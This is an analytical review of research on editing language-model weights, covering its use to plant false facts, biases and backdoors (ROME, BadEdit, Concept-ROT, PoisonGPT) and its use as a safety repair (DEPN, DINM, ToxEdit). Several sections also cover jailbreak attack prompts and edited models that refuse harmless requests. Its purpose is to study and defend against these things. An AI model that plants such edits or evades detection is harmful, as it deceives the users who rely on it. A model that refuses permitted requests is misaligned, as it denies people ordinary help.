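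Article 15 would probably cover a bank that built a loan system on a backdoored model, because the Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It would not protect a journalist who downloads an edited chatbot to help with news articles, and it places no duty on the platform that hosts the chatbot. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that Article 55 deals with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Following an amendment in 2026, Article 15 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

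Specialists have become more aware of the risk since the position paper came out. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* describes a project on "fact injection attacks" and names ROME as a tool attackers could adapt. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) offers a standard test of how planted facts distort a model's reasoning.

### Who would be hurt

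The position paper rates four groups of people on how exposed they are and how much damage an attack would do. Creators build models from scratch, and fine-tuners adapt existing models to a field such as medicine or programming. Direct users run an open-weight model themselves or use one through an online service. Indirect users only read or use what other people produce with a model, often without knowing that a model was involved.

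| Group | Vulnerability | Likelihood of attack | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | low | high | high |
| Fine-tuners | low | high | medium |
| Direct users | medium | high | medium |
| Indirect users | high | high | medium |

Model creators have the skill to protect themselves, and the paper considers a successful attack on them very unlikely unless an employee carries it out. The impact would be high because so many others rely on their models. If someone republished an altered Llama 3, for example, it could harm millions of users and the creator's reputation. Indirect users are the most vulnerable because they can't tell where the text came from, and they may pass a falsehood on to friends.

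The authors based these ratings on their own judgement of each group's skills and resources, without surveying anyone or counting attacks. They rated likelihood "high" for every group, so that column doesn't help to rank them. The impact ratings are debatable too. The paper's example of a direct user is a journalist whose articles could spread a planted falsehood to millions of readers, which sounds worse than the "medium" impact it assigns to direct users.

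### Three objections

Youssef and colleagues answer three objections to their view. One is that editing ruins models, which would make it useless for a secret attack. Researchers had found that some single ROME edits made a model collapse, and that long runs of ROME or MEMIT edits made it forget earlier edits and eventually stop working. Youssef and colleagues reply that later versions of ROME avoid the collapse, and that most of the damage appeared in locate-then-edit methods, so attackers could use a different type of method.

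They could have replied more simply that an attacker may need only one edit. Yang and colleagues found that average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row, which matters to maintainers. This finding weakens the view of editing as repair more than the view of editing as a threat.

Another objection is that few people use open-weight models, since most of the public uses services such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers control the weights. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer a model they can run themselves, and that their work reaches many other people. They add that an employee of the developer could edit a proprietary model. Both points are reasonable, though the paper gives no figures for how many people indirectly depend on open-weight models.

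The last objection is that editing adds no new risk, because unedited models already produce bias and misinformation and may already contain backdoors. Youssef and colleagues reply that an edit can be more targeted and more severe. Many methods for detecting bias and misinformation look for patterns across a model's answers, and a single planted falsehood may not produce one.

That reply compares edited models with unedited ones. It doesn't answer a harder version of the objection, that anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune them.

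### What editing adds to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also work from a single example, so editing has little advantage in the amount of data it needs. Editing isn't clearly faster either. The method in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, which trains a small part of the model, took about 0.3 seconds per fact on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, compared with about 10 seconds for MEMIT and 12 for AlphaEdit. These are averages over 3,000 facts, so they are a weaker guide to how long an attacker would need to change only one. Still, if every option takes seconds or minutes, time is unlikely to decide which one the attacker picks. Editing isn't much more accessible either, as the paper's fine-tuning method also runs in LlamaFactory, a general toolkit for fine-tuning.

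The fairest comparison of precision is between single edits under realistic marking. Yang and colleagues tested ROME against FT-M, the single-layer form of fine-tuning, on three models and three datasets. The table shows how often each method installed the new answer, as a percentage.

| Model | Dataset | ROME | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | zsRE | 74.1 | 56.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | CounterFact | 83.6 | 86.7 |
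| Llama-2-7b-chat | QAEdit | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| Mistral-7b | zsRE | 60.8 | 44.1 |
| Mistral-7b | CounterFact | 86.6 | 73.3 |
| Mistral-7b | QAEdit | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3-8b | zsRE | 82.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3-8b | CounterFact | 87.7 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3-8b | QAEdit | 69.1 | 56.0 |

ROME beat FT-M in five of the nine comparisons and lost in four. Its winning margins were mostly larger, so it has some advantage for editing a single fact, but an attacker who used FT-M instead would do only slightly worse on CounterFact, the dataset of false facts.

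Fine-tuning does better when there are many facts to install. After 3,000 zsRE edits to the Llama 3 model, the method in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* had installed 99.0% of the answers, compared with 64.5% for AlphaEdit. The fine-tuned model averaged 57.0 on general tests, compared with 57.3 before. On CounterFact, MEMIT carried false facts over to varied prompts more often than fine-tuning did (48.5% against 33.2%), but the model's general score fell to 19.3, which any user would notice.

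A planted answer is also less useful to an attacker if the model abandons it under questioning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model absorbs a planted claim. They put 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including one that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

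AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often installing one consequence of a claim without the others. Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that supported the claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, usually produced a belief that the model applied in its work and defended in the debate. Beliefs that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were more fragile.

The test was somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because Slocum and colleagues used whole invented stories and had to break them into single sentences for AlphaEdit. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer to one question may not care how deeply the falsehood is implanted. But anyone who wants a model to reason from a falsehood and keep asserting it when challenged would do better with fine-tuning, if they are willing to generate the documents.

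The position paper stresses that editing is stealthy because it changes few weights and adds no delay. By the paper's own comparison, full fine-tuning adds no delay either. It changes far more weights, but people expect this of a model described as fine-tuned. In the paper's news summariser example, the attacker has to fine-tune the model anyway, and could put the falsehoods in the training data instead of editing the model.

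Editing may pose more of a risk as a way around defences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests *BadEdit* against three defences designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. A defence against training won't necessarily stop someone from changing the weights directly, so developers of tamper-resistant models need to test for both.

Editing gives attackers a convenient extra tool, but they could do most of the same things without it. The position paper's stronger argument is about platforms, and it applies to any change to a shared model. Youssef and colleagues seem to accept this when they say verification should cover fine-tuning and adapters as well as edits.

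### The proposals, and what platforms have adopted

Besides calling for more research on detecting and reversing edits, the position paper makes three proposals. Platforms should verify that a published model resulted from the changes its publisher describes. Developers should look for ways to train models so that any edit made without a private key destroys their general abilities. Platforms should also offer a voluntary badge to publishers who declare which editing method they used and which facts they changed, and display their models more prominently.

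The key is the most ambitious idea and, according to the paper itself, may be hard to build. It would have to block fine-tuning too, or attackers would use that instead. It would also stop independent researchers from repairing a model unless the developer gave them the key, and the freedom to change a model is a large part of why people want open weights. The badge is easy to introduce but weak, since a malicious publisher can leave it off or lie. It would help only if users learned to distrust models without one.

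Model signing comes closest to adoption. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher uses a private key to sign a list of the model's files and their digital fingerprints. Anyone can then check that the files came from that publisher and that nobody has altered them since. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle platform that signs each model automatically on upload.

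Signing a model makes it harder to pass off an altered copy of Llama as Meta's own. But a signature doesn't verify how the publisher made the model, so an attacker could edit a model and sign it under their own name. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, the project that supplies the signing tools, describes trusted records of how models are produced as a future step.

Hugging Face's *Changelog* lists two related changes in 2026. In May, the company added a filter that hides every derived model and shows only original base models. In June, it let publishers upload directly from automated build systems without storing a password-like token there, where it could be stolen. The filter may help cautious users avoid altered models, but it doesn't check any of them. No major platform appears to have introduced an edit badge.

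### Malicious edits outside research

The most frequently cited example is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of EleutherAI, which made the original. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark. This shows that a general safety benchmark can miss an edit, but ToxiGen is a weak test of stealth here because nobody would expect a change to one fact about the moon to affect a toxicity score.

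PoisonGPT was a demonstration by Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security, a company that was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from. Their article invites readers to join the waiting list. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page said that the model was for research and didn't come from the real EleutherAI, but didn't reveal the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company made the experiment public. PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, an unofficial copy of an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, classes the demonstration as an exercise.

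Some later accounts omit this distinction. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, says that the threat of models with hidden behaviour "has already happened in the wild" and gives PoisonGPT as its example.

In the documented cases, attackers have used Hugging Face to spread malware rather than edited models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The main campaign hid a program for taking over Windows computers inside model files. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports a wave of fake copies of well-known models. One of the most popular copies contained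 no neural network. *Hugging Face*, from heise online, describes an earlier case of two models with hidden code, apparently uploaded to test the technique.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that thousands of models on the site also have their safeguards removed, but are openly labelled as such.

There seems to be no documented case of someone outside research secretly editing a false fact, a bias or a backdoor into a language model and passing it on to users. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because Düzgün's scan looked for malware and would not have found a changed fact, and a user who met one would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. The fake models show that people will download a model from an impostor, which an attacker with an edited model would also need them to do. The attackers caught so far may have preferred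 malware because it gives them immediate control of a computer, while a planted falsehood has no effect until somebody asks a question that brings it up and believes the answer.

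## The view that both uses deserve equal attention

Nobody has documented a malicious edit outside research, and the repairs that Zhang and colleagues tested often failed, so neither use is obviously the main one. Some researchers conclude that the field should take both seriously. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which presents a way to edit individual components of a model without training, calls weight editing "inherently dual-use" and lists the removal of safeguards among its dangers. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) says researchers should develop defences alongside new editing abilities. But both papers are about improving editing methods, and each discusses these concerns in only one paragraph at the end.

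*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states this view more fully. The review covers the safety of language models from training data to commercial use. Its authors, about 100 in all, include inventors of both *BadEdit* and DINM, so they were well placed to treat both uses fairly. They call editing "dual-edged" and describe it as "demanding equal attention in both offensive and defensive research agendas".

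### How the Full Stack review divides editing

The Full Stack reviewers give attack and defence a passage each. The attack passage, about 175 words long, covers four pieces of work. One study introduced the term "editing attack" and used ROME and IKE to insert harmful, false and biased content. *BadEdit* and Concept-ROT both plant backdoors, and Concept-ROT's trigger is a whole topic instead of particular words. The fourth is DEPN, which the reviewers describe as a way to make a model reveal private data.

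The passage on editing as a defence is about 55 words long. It describes DINM in one sentence, then cites three more papers together as examples of protective editing. One of the three, "Model Editing Can Hurt General Abilities of Large Language Models", studies the damage that editing does. The reviewers also cite it a few paragraphs earlier to support a claim that locate-then-edit methods have made breakthroughs.

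A table then sorts eight methods by use. PEM, the only one not yet described, isolates a harmful ability in a small add-on module and subtracts it from the model.

| Method | Attack | Backdoor | Defence | Changes parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| IKE | yes | – | – | no |
| AlphaEdit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *BadEdit* | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Concept-ROT | yes | yes | no | yes |
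| DEPN | yes | no | no | yes |
| DINM | no | no | yes | yes |
| PEM | no | no | yes | yes |

By this count, six methods serve attack and four serve defence. The table mixes general tools such as ROME with methods built for one purpose, and it doesn't show how well any of them work. AlphaEdit gets a "yes" in every column, but the accompanying text cites no study that used it for an attack, a backdoor or a defence.

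The chapter's roadmap for the field instead emphasizes editing as safety repair. The reviewers argue that developers retrain models for safety only occasionally, and that editing could provide quick, narrow fixes for new risks that appear in between. They predict that editing and conventional safety training will become the "twin pillars" of safety.

They don't support this big prediction. The roadmap for editing has no citations, even for the claim that edits are orders of magnitude faster than safety training, whereas the roadmap for unlearning in the same chapter has dozens. They list "stable editing" as one of editing's four advantages, but under that heading they explain that too many edits can damage a model. They also call changing a model's original parameters relatively risky and suggest that external modules may become the main approach.

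The roadmap does include some work on attacks. Of the four future directions meant to show editing's "unique value proposition", the first is better-hidden backdoors and the other three are protective.

The Full Stack reviewers also write that nobody had researched a specific defence against editing attacks. This is wrong or at least badly overstated, since a paper on detecting edits had appeared in May 2024 and Youssef and colleagues had reviewed existing countermeasures by February 2025. The reviewers might reply that detecting an edit doesn't stop it, but *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, from the same year, more accurately describes work on countermeasures as limited and mostly about classifying edits.

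Some of the trouble here is that "defence" can mean either using editing to protect a model, as DINM does, or protecting a model against malicious editing. A reviewer could give repair and attack equal coverage and still leave out protection against attacks, which is roughly what happened in this review.

### Whether DEPN protects private data or exposes it

The Full Stack reviewers say that DEPN uses ROME to edit "private neurons" so that the model outputs sensitive information. Zhang and colleagues instead describe DEPN as a way to reduce leaks. The original paper supports the second description. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) set out in *DEPN* to make models forget private data, and they don't use ROME.

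Their method first looks for the neurons that contribute most to a leak. Take one neuron whose normal activation is β, and let P(a) be the probability that the model produces the private text when that neuron's activation is a. DEPN raises the activation from zero to β in m = 20 steps, measures the slope of P at each step, and adds up the results:

score = (β/m) × [P′(β/m) + P′(2β/m) + … + P′(β)].

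This sum approximates the integral of P′ from 0 to β, which is P(β) − P(0), so the score estimates how much turning the neuron off lowers the probability of a leak. If a model produces someone's phone number with probability 0.30 normally and 0.10 with the neuron off, the score is about 0.20. DEPN then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero. When it handles many private texts together, it picks the neurons that matter most for each text and selects those picked most often.

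Wu and colleagues tested this on BERT, a 2018 language model, after training it on emails from the energy company Enron. They used a score called exposure to measure how easily phone numbers could be extracted from the model. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible phone numbers minus the base-2 logarithm of the true number's rank, with the most likely number ranked first by the probability the model assigns it. Lowering exposure by one point therefore doubles the true number's rank, making it twice as hard to find.

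| Test | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 phone numbers | 15.74 | 9.78 |
| 20 phone numbers, with random neurons set to zero instead | 15.54 | 12.48 |
| 1,000 phone numbers | 8.32 | 8.03 |
| Prompt worded as in the training emails | 12.52 | 9.77 |
| Least affected rewording of that prompt | 13.04 | 12.84 |

In the first test, the true numbers typically moved about 60 times further down the list. The model's general ability to predict the emails hardly changed, and the process took less than 5% of the time needed to train the model on them.

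DEPN is therefore a defence, though not a very good one. Setting random neurons to zero achieved more than half of the improvement. With 1,000 phone numbers, the method barely improved privacy and made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Wu and colleagues call their method robust to different prompts because exposure fell for every wording they tried. But it fell by only 0.2 to 0.5 points for three of the five rewordings, which would not stop anyone who tried rewording the prompt. Their results for names are hard to interpret because the reported scores (1.21 before and 1.15 after) are higher than 1, the maximum their formula allows.

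A competing method that adds noise during training cut exposure to 3.12 but made the model much worse at predicting text. A developer would also have to use it before finding out about a leak.

The Full Stack reviewers may have made this mistake because DEPN resembles ROME. *Leaking LoRa* (2025), a study of password leaks in language models, notes the resemblance but adds that DEPN switches neurons off instead of replacing what they store, a difference that someone reading quickly could have missed. The reviewers may also have been thinking of a misuse of DEPN, since a map of the neurons that hold private data might help someone extract that data. But Wu and colleagues didn't test this, and the reviewers cite nobody who did.

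The Full Stack review also contradicts itself. Its section on unlearning cites DEPN among techniques that counteract unwanted knowledge and groups it with methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, but its table lists DEPN as changing them. Ningyu Zhang, lead author of the review that described DEPN correctly, is also a co-author of the Full Stack review. It has about 100 authors, so perhaps nobody felt responsible for checking.

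Moving DEPN to the right column changes the table's totals from six against four to five each.

Editing can expose private data in a different way. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that the weight changes made by locate-then-edit methods can reveal the edited data. A developer who edits a model to hide someone's address could therefore give the address away to an attacker who obtains the weight change. The paper proposes disguising the change so that it has the same effect on the edited facts but points an attacker to decoys. The attack would have been a good example for the Full Stack review's passage on attacks, but the paper came out too late.

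### Editing an agent's behaviour in both directions

Researchers can compare the two uses directly by applying the same editing methods to both. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents, which are language models that act on someone's behalf. The edits change what a model says it would do in a situation, or whether it judges an action to be right. In one scenario, a student is discussing a group project with teammates. The good answer is to share the credit, and the bad one is to exaggerate one's own part.

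Their benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from 10 datasets, ranging from everyday manners to hard moral dilemmas. They tested nine open-weight models and 20 proprietary ones, all from 2025 or earlier. They compared ROME, FT-M (a fine-tuning method) and ICE (an in-context method) on five small open-weight models. They could use only ICE on the proprietary models because they had no access to the weights.

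Huang and colleagues show their success rates only in bar charts, without figures, which makes the two directions hard to compare exactly. Their main findings are still clear:

- ROME and FT-M worked well on the open-weight models in both directions.
- ICE worked much better on the proprietary models for good behaviour than for bad.
- Newer proprietary models resisted bad edits better than older ones. Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, did better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o.

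Huang and colleagues attribute the gap on proprietary models partly to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse unethical instructions and follow ethical ones. This makes sense because an in-context edit is a kind of instruction. Some of the gap might also come from their score, which is the share of answers that match the target after the edit. Good answers that the model would have given anyway could therefore count as successes for benevolent editing.

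Whether editing does more good or harm therefore seems to depend on the attacker's access to the model. Safety training gives some protection against an attacker who controls only the prompt, but it did little to stop ROME or FT-M, which change the weights directly. The phrase "double-edged sword" is fair for an open-weight model but overstates the threat from outsiders to a proprietary one.

The side effects were also similar in both directions. Huang and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five edits.

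| Test | Before | ROME, malicious | ROME, benevolent | FT-M, malicious | FT-M, benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 62.2 | 61.8 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| Factual questions | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 32.7 |
| Mathematics | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Textual inference | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.1 |

No score moved by more than 1.2 points, and nobody could tell from these tests which edits were malicious. The mathematics score is suspiciously high for such a small model, so the marking may have been lenient, but that would affect both directions equally.

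Moral behaviour was less stable. A single edit could change how a model responded to other moral scenarios, including unrelated ones. Huang and colleagues present this as a sign of how powerful editing is, but it's also a failure of locality by their own formal definition of editing. An attacker might welcome the extra harm, but a maintainer correcting one bad answer would also unintentionally change the model's moral judgements elsewhere, and the usual tests of knowledge and reasoning wouldn't reveal it.

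The evidence for these wider changes is stronger for harmful edits than for beneficial ones. In the conference version of the paper, the main charts of these changes show only malicious edits. A smaller chart covers both kinds of edit for two Llama models. In that chart, ROME and FT-M had large effects in both directions, while ICE improved behaviour only slightly.

Another problem with treating the two uses as mirror images is that someone has to decide which behaviour is good. In one of the dataset's harder scenarios, the family of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak asks a doctor to end the patient's suffering. The dataset labels refusal as the good action, but many thoughtful people would disagree, and the case was included because it is ambiguous. Here, the "benevolent" and "malicious" edits would make the model take opposite sides of a moral dispute.

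Huang and colleagues tested both uses seriously, but they acknowledge that they didn't study any way to prevent or detect malicious edits. Their main precaution is to share the full benchmark only with vetted researchers, although they also write that they have released the dataset on GitHub.

### What equal attention could mean

Equal attention is hard to object to, partly because the phrase is vague. The simplest interpretation is that a reviewer gives both uses about the same number of words, studies and table rows. The Full Stack review comes close to this. Its attack passage is about three times as long as its defence passage, but its roadmap is mostly about protection, and the corrected table is split evenly between the two uses.

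Equal space for the two uses is easy to check but has little value. If researchers had published twenty good studies of attacks and two of repairs, a reviewer who insisted on equal space would have to pad the discussion of repairs or cut the discussion of attacks.

A more demanding interpretation is that reviewers should hold both uses to the same standard of evidence. For every method, they would report what it changed, in which model, how often it worked, whether the change survived rewording, and what else it damaged. The Full Stack review does well on the space it gives each use, but it fails this test. It explains how each attack is supposed to work but gives most of the defences no more than a citation, and it cites no source for its largest claims about the future of repair. It classes a privacy defence as an attack and a study of damage as a defence. It also gives no success rate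 for any of the eight methods, so readers can't tell that DEPN barely worked on 1,000 phone numbers.

*A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2025) gives several impressive figures for editing as a repair but only a brief caution about attacks. It reports a locality of 92% for ROME, whereas Meng and colleagues reported 75.4% for GPT-2 XL on their own dataset. A reviewer who applied an equal standard would need to do more than add figures, and would also have to say which model and test the 92% figure came from.

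Equal attention could also mean attention in proportion to each use's likely consequences, which could justify very unequal coverage. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model has good reason to read mostly about attacks, while a company that keeps its weights private may care more about whether its repairs last. But nobody has good estimates of how often either use matters in practice. The risk ratings by Youssef and colleagues rest on their own judgement, and the Full Stack review cites no safety patch that a company has deployed.

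The risks and benefits of model editing may differ even though one method can be used for both repair and attack, because repair often has to meet a higher standard. An edit that protects a phone number has to work however someone words the request, while a person trying to get the number needs only one wording that works. In DEPN's results, exposure fell by 2.75 points for the original wording but by only 0.2 for one of the alternatives. Attackers could therefore still have an advantage if repair and attack had equal success rates.

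An equal standard of evidence is the most useful of these aims for a reviewer. Readers can make up for a short passage by following its references, but they have no reason to look up DEPN if a review has already given them a wrong description of it. Judging risk also depends on getting such details right. Unlike an estimate of risk, an equal standard requires no new data, and reading the abstract would have been enough for the reviewers to describe DEPN correctly.

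## How well editing removes unsafe behaviour, and what it damages

The Full Stack review gives DINM less attention than it deserves, since much of the later work on editing for safety either builds on it or tries to fix it. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method together with a benchmark, SafeEdit, and reported large gains on two models with 7 billion parameters each. Other researchers have since applied stricter tests, and some of the gains did not hold up.

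### How DINM works

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) is named after the monitoring of a patient's nerves during surgery. It learns from a single example, which consists of a harmful question wrapped in an attack prompt (text meant to get past the model's safety training), an unsafe answer and a safe refusal.

ROME can't easily use such an example. It needs the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, to find the right key, and a long manipulative request has no obvious subject. DINM looks at the answers instead:

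1. It runs the safe and unsafe answers through the model and records the hidden state, the vector of internal activity, after each layer.
2. It picks the layer where the two hidden states are furthest apart, meaning the layer ℓ that maximizes ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖. Mengru Wang and colleagues call this the toxic layer.
3. It freezes the whole model except for one matrix in that layer, the second matrix of the feed-forward part. ROME edits the same kind of matrix.
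4. It adjusts that matrix over a few steps of gradient descent.

The quantity it minimizes has two terms. Write P for the original model's probabilities and P′ for those of the model during editing:

L = c · L_edit + L_keep,

L_edit = −log P′(safe refusal | harmful request),

L_keep = KL(P′ ‖ P) on an ordinary question.

The first term gets smaller as the refusal becomes more likely. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they match, so it penalizes any change in how the model answers the ordinary question. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. DINM therefore finds its target as a locate-then-edit method does, but it makes the edit by briefly fine-tuning one matrix.

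Besides editing the model, DINM adds a sentence to the end of every user's request, both during editing and afterwards, telling the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

### The SafeEdit benchmark and the 2024 results

To build SafeEdit, Mengru Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 540 harmful questions, 60 in each of nine categories, and combined them with 48 attack prompts. GPT-4 also wrote the safe answers, and an older OpenAI model wrote the unsafe ones. A classifier with about 97% accuracy labels an edited model's answers as safe or unsafe.

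The benchmark first checks whether the edited model refuses the request it was edited on. It then checks four variations: the harmful question without an attack prompt, the same question with a new attack prompt, a new question with the same attack prompt, and a new question with a new attack prompt. The average over these four is the generalised detoxification rate. DINM roughly doubled this rate. LLaMA2-7B-Chat went from 43.51% to 86.74%, and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which started at 47.30%, rose to 96.84%. MEND reached only 62.47% and 66.12%, respectively.

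That is a large effect from one example, but the team's own comparison shows that a good part of it comes from the added sentence. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on the hardest variation, in which both the question and the attack prompt are new.

| Version | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2 | 48.7 |
| Edit only | 52.2 | 60.6 |
| Added sentence only | 55.3 | 74.8 |
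| Edit and added sentence | 77.5 | 93.6 |

On both models, adding the sentence without editing worked better than editing without the sentence. Combining them worked better still, so the edit does help. However, the best argument for editing an open-weight model was that the repair is distributed with the weights, and the sentence is not. Someone who downloads the edited model and leaves out the sentence gets only the effect of the edit, shown in the second row.

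Editing a random layer instead of the right one cut the average over all five tests from 96.6% to 67.9% on Mistral, but only from 88.6% to 80.3% on LLaMA2. Removing the term that protects ordinary answers had surprisingly little effect, raising the average of the side-effect scores slightly on LLaMA2 and lowering it slightly on Mistral.

Mengru Wang and colleagues called the damage from editing relatively minor. LLaMA2's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55.2% to 53.4%, and its score for summarising articles fell from 22.3 to 20.2. Mistral lost more, falling from 51.2% to 47.5% on trivia and from 16.4 to 13.0 on summaries. DINM also tended to make the models repeat themselves, and edited models sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court.

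A separate test also compared DINM with two standard forms of safety training, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DINM gave more safe answers than either. On Mistral, both forms of training cut the trivia score to about 10% or less. That comparison overstates DINM's advantage, because a developer who got that result from safety training would presumably change the settings and try again.

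Mengru Wang's team hypothesises that DINM erases toxic content from the model, whereas safety training only bypasses it. The evidence is thin. A probe trained to detect toxicity in the weights found only 2.72% less of it after DINM, which is far from erasure. The team also reports that DINM, unlike safety training, did not change the activations entering the edited matrix, but this was guaranteed because DINM changes nothing before that matrix.

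### Refusing harmless requests

A safety score alone doesn't show whether editing has made a model refuse harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this excessive refusal over-editing, and gives the example of an edited model that declines to answer "How do I get better at aiming with my slingshot?"

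SafeEdit's tests of side effects used trivia and summaries, which don't look much like the requests people send to a chatbot. Lu and colleagues added a more realistic test, which gives harmless requests to the original and edited models and scores how similar their answers are in meaning, out of 100. They also proposed a method called ToxEdit. The table compares it with DINM on three models, using the same average over SafeEdit's four variations as before.

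| Model | Safe answers, DINM (%) | Safe answers, ToxEdit (%) | Similarity on harmless requests, DINM | Similarity on harmless requests, ToxEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 99.4 | 98.6 | 3.9 | 95.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 86.7 | 98.7 | 13.6 | 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 74.0 | 98.0 | 66.2 | 94.6 |

DINM scored 99.4% on LLaMA3, but the edited model's answers to harmless requests had almost nothing in common with the original ones (a score of 3.9). The fluency score on those requests also fell from 7.89 to 1.20, so the answers were almost certainly bad and not merely different. The trivia score fell only from 64.8% to 63.0%, so a company that checked nothing else could have released a chatbot that was useless for conversation without knowing it.

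The Mistral row shows another limit. DINM scored 96.84% on Mistral-7B-v0.1 in 2024, but 74.0% on the instruction-tuned version, and 49.3% when Lu and colleagues kept the attack prompt and changed the question.

ToxEdit avoids over-editing by applying the edit only to requests it classifies as harmful. It does this with a simple classifier (a support vector machine) that takes as input the hidden state at the last word of the request. Lu and colleagues trained the classifier on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and placed it in the layer where it was most accurate. Requests classified as harmful go through an edited copy of the matrix, and all others go through the original.

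This works well in the tests, but it doesn't make the edit more precise. When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and sent every request through the edited copy, similarity on LLaMA3 fell from 95.4 to 6.7, about the same as DINM. Nearly all the protection of harmless answers therefore comes from the classifier, which also has to be trained on the right kind of attack. Without jailbreak examples in its training data, the rate of safe answers under new attack prompts fell from 99.0% to 75.9%.

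ToxEdit is effectively a filter built into the model, with a classifier that controls when an edited matrix is used. That may work well for a company that runs its own model. For an open-weight model, it loses some of the advantage of editing, because the original weights remain and work as before if someone removes the classifier.

### When a model looks safe because it has broken down

In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) read the answers that safety classifiers had passed and found that many were gibberish. When asked how to hack a cash machine, an edited model might reply "Car. Car. Car. Car." The classifier marks this answer as safe because it isn't harmful. The researchers call this pseudo-detoxification.

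One study tested DINM and FT-M, the single-layer form of fine-tuning, on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers applied DINM to 50 SafeEdit examples and counted unsafe and repetitive answers. Unsafe answers nearly disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable breakdown.

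Dong and colleagues tried five learning rates and up to 15 editing steps, and found that stronger edits produced fewer unsafe answers but more repetition. The gentlest edits left the model coherent but didn't make it safe. For the rest of the study, they counted unsafe answers and repetitive answers equally as failures, and chose the settings with the fewest failures for each model. Those settings did not always work as well on a different set of questions.

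It's hard to say how far this undermines the 2024 figures, because nobody seems to have worked out how much of the 96.84% was gibberish. Some of it probably was, since Mengru Wang's team had themselves reported repetition and the fluency score on Mistral had dropped.

A maintainer will also want to make more than one repair. Dong and colleagues edited each model on ten unsafe requests in sequence, testing it on all ten after every edit. Failures fell steadily only on Llama2-7B. On Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, repetitive output came to dominate as the edits accumulated. On Ministral-8B, the edits interfered with each other and the number of unsafe answers rose. Even Qwen2-7B, which did best in the earlier test, got worse after the eighth edit. The team tried only one random order, so another might have done better, but a repair method that depends on the order of edits isn't much use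 for urgent fixes.

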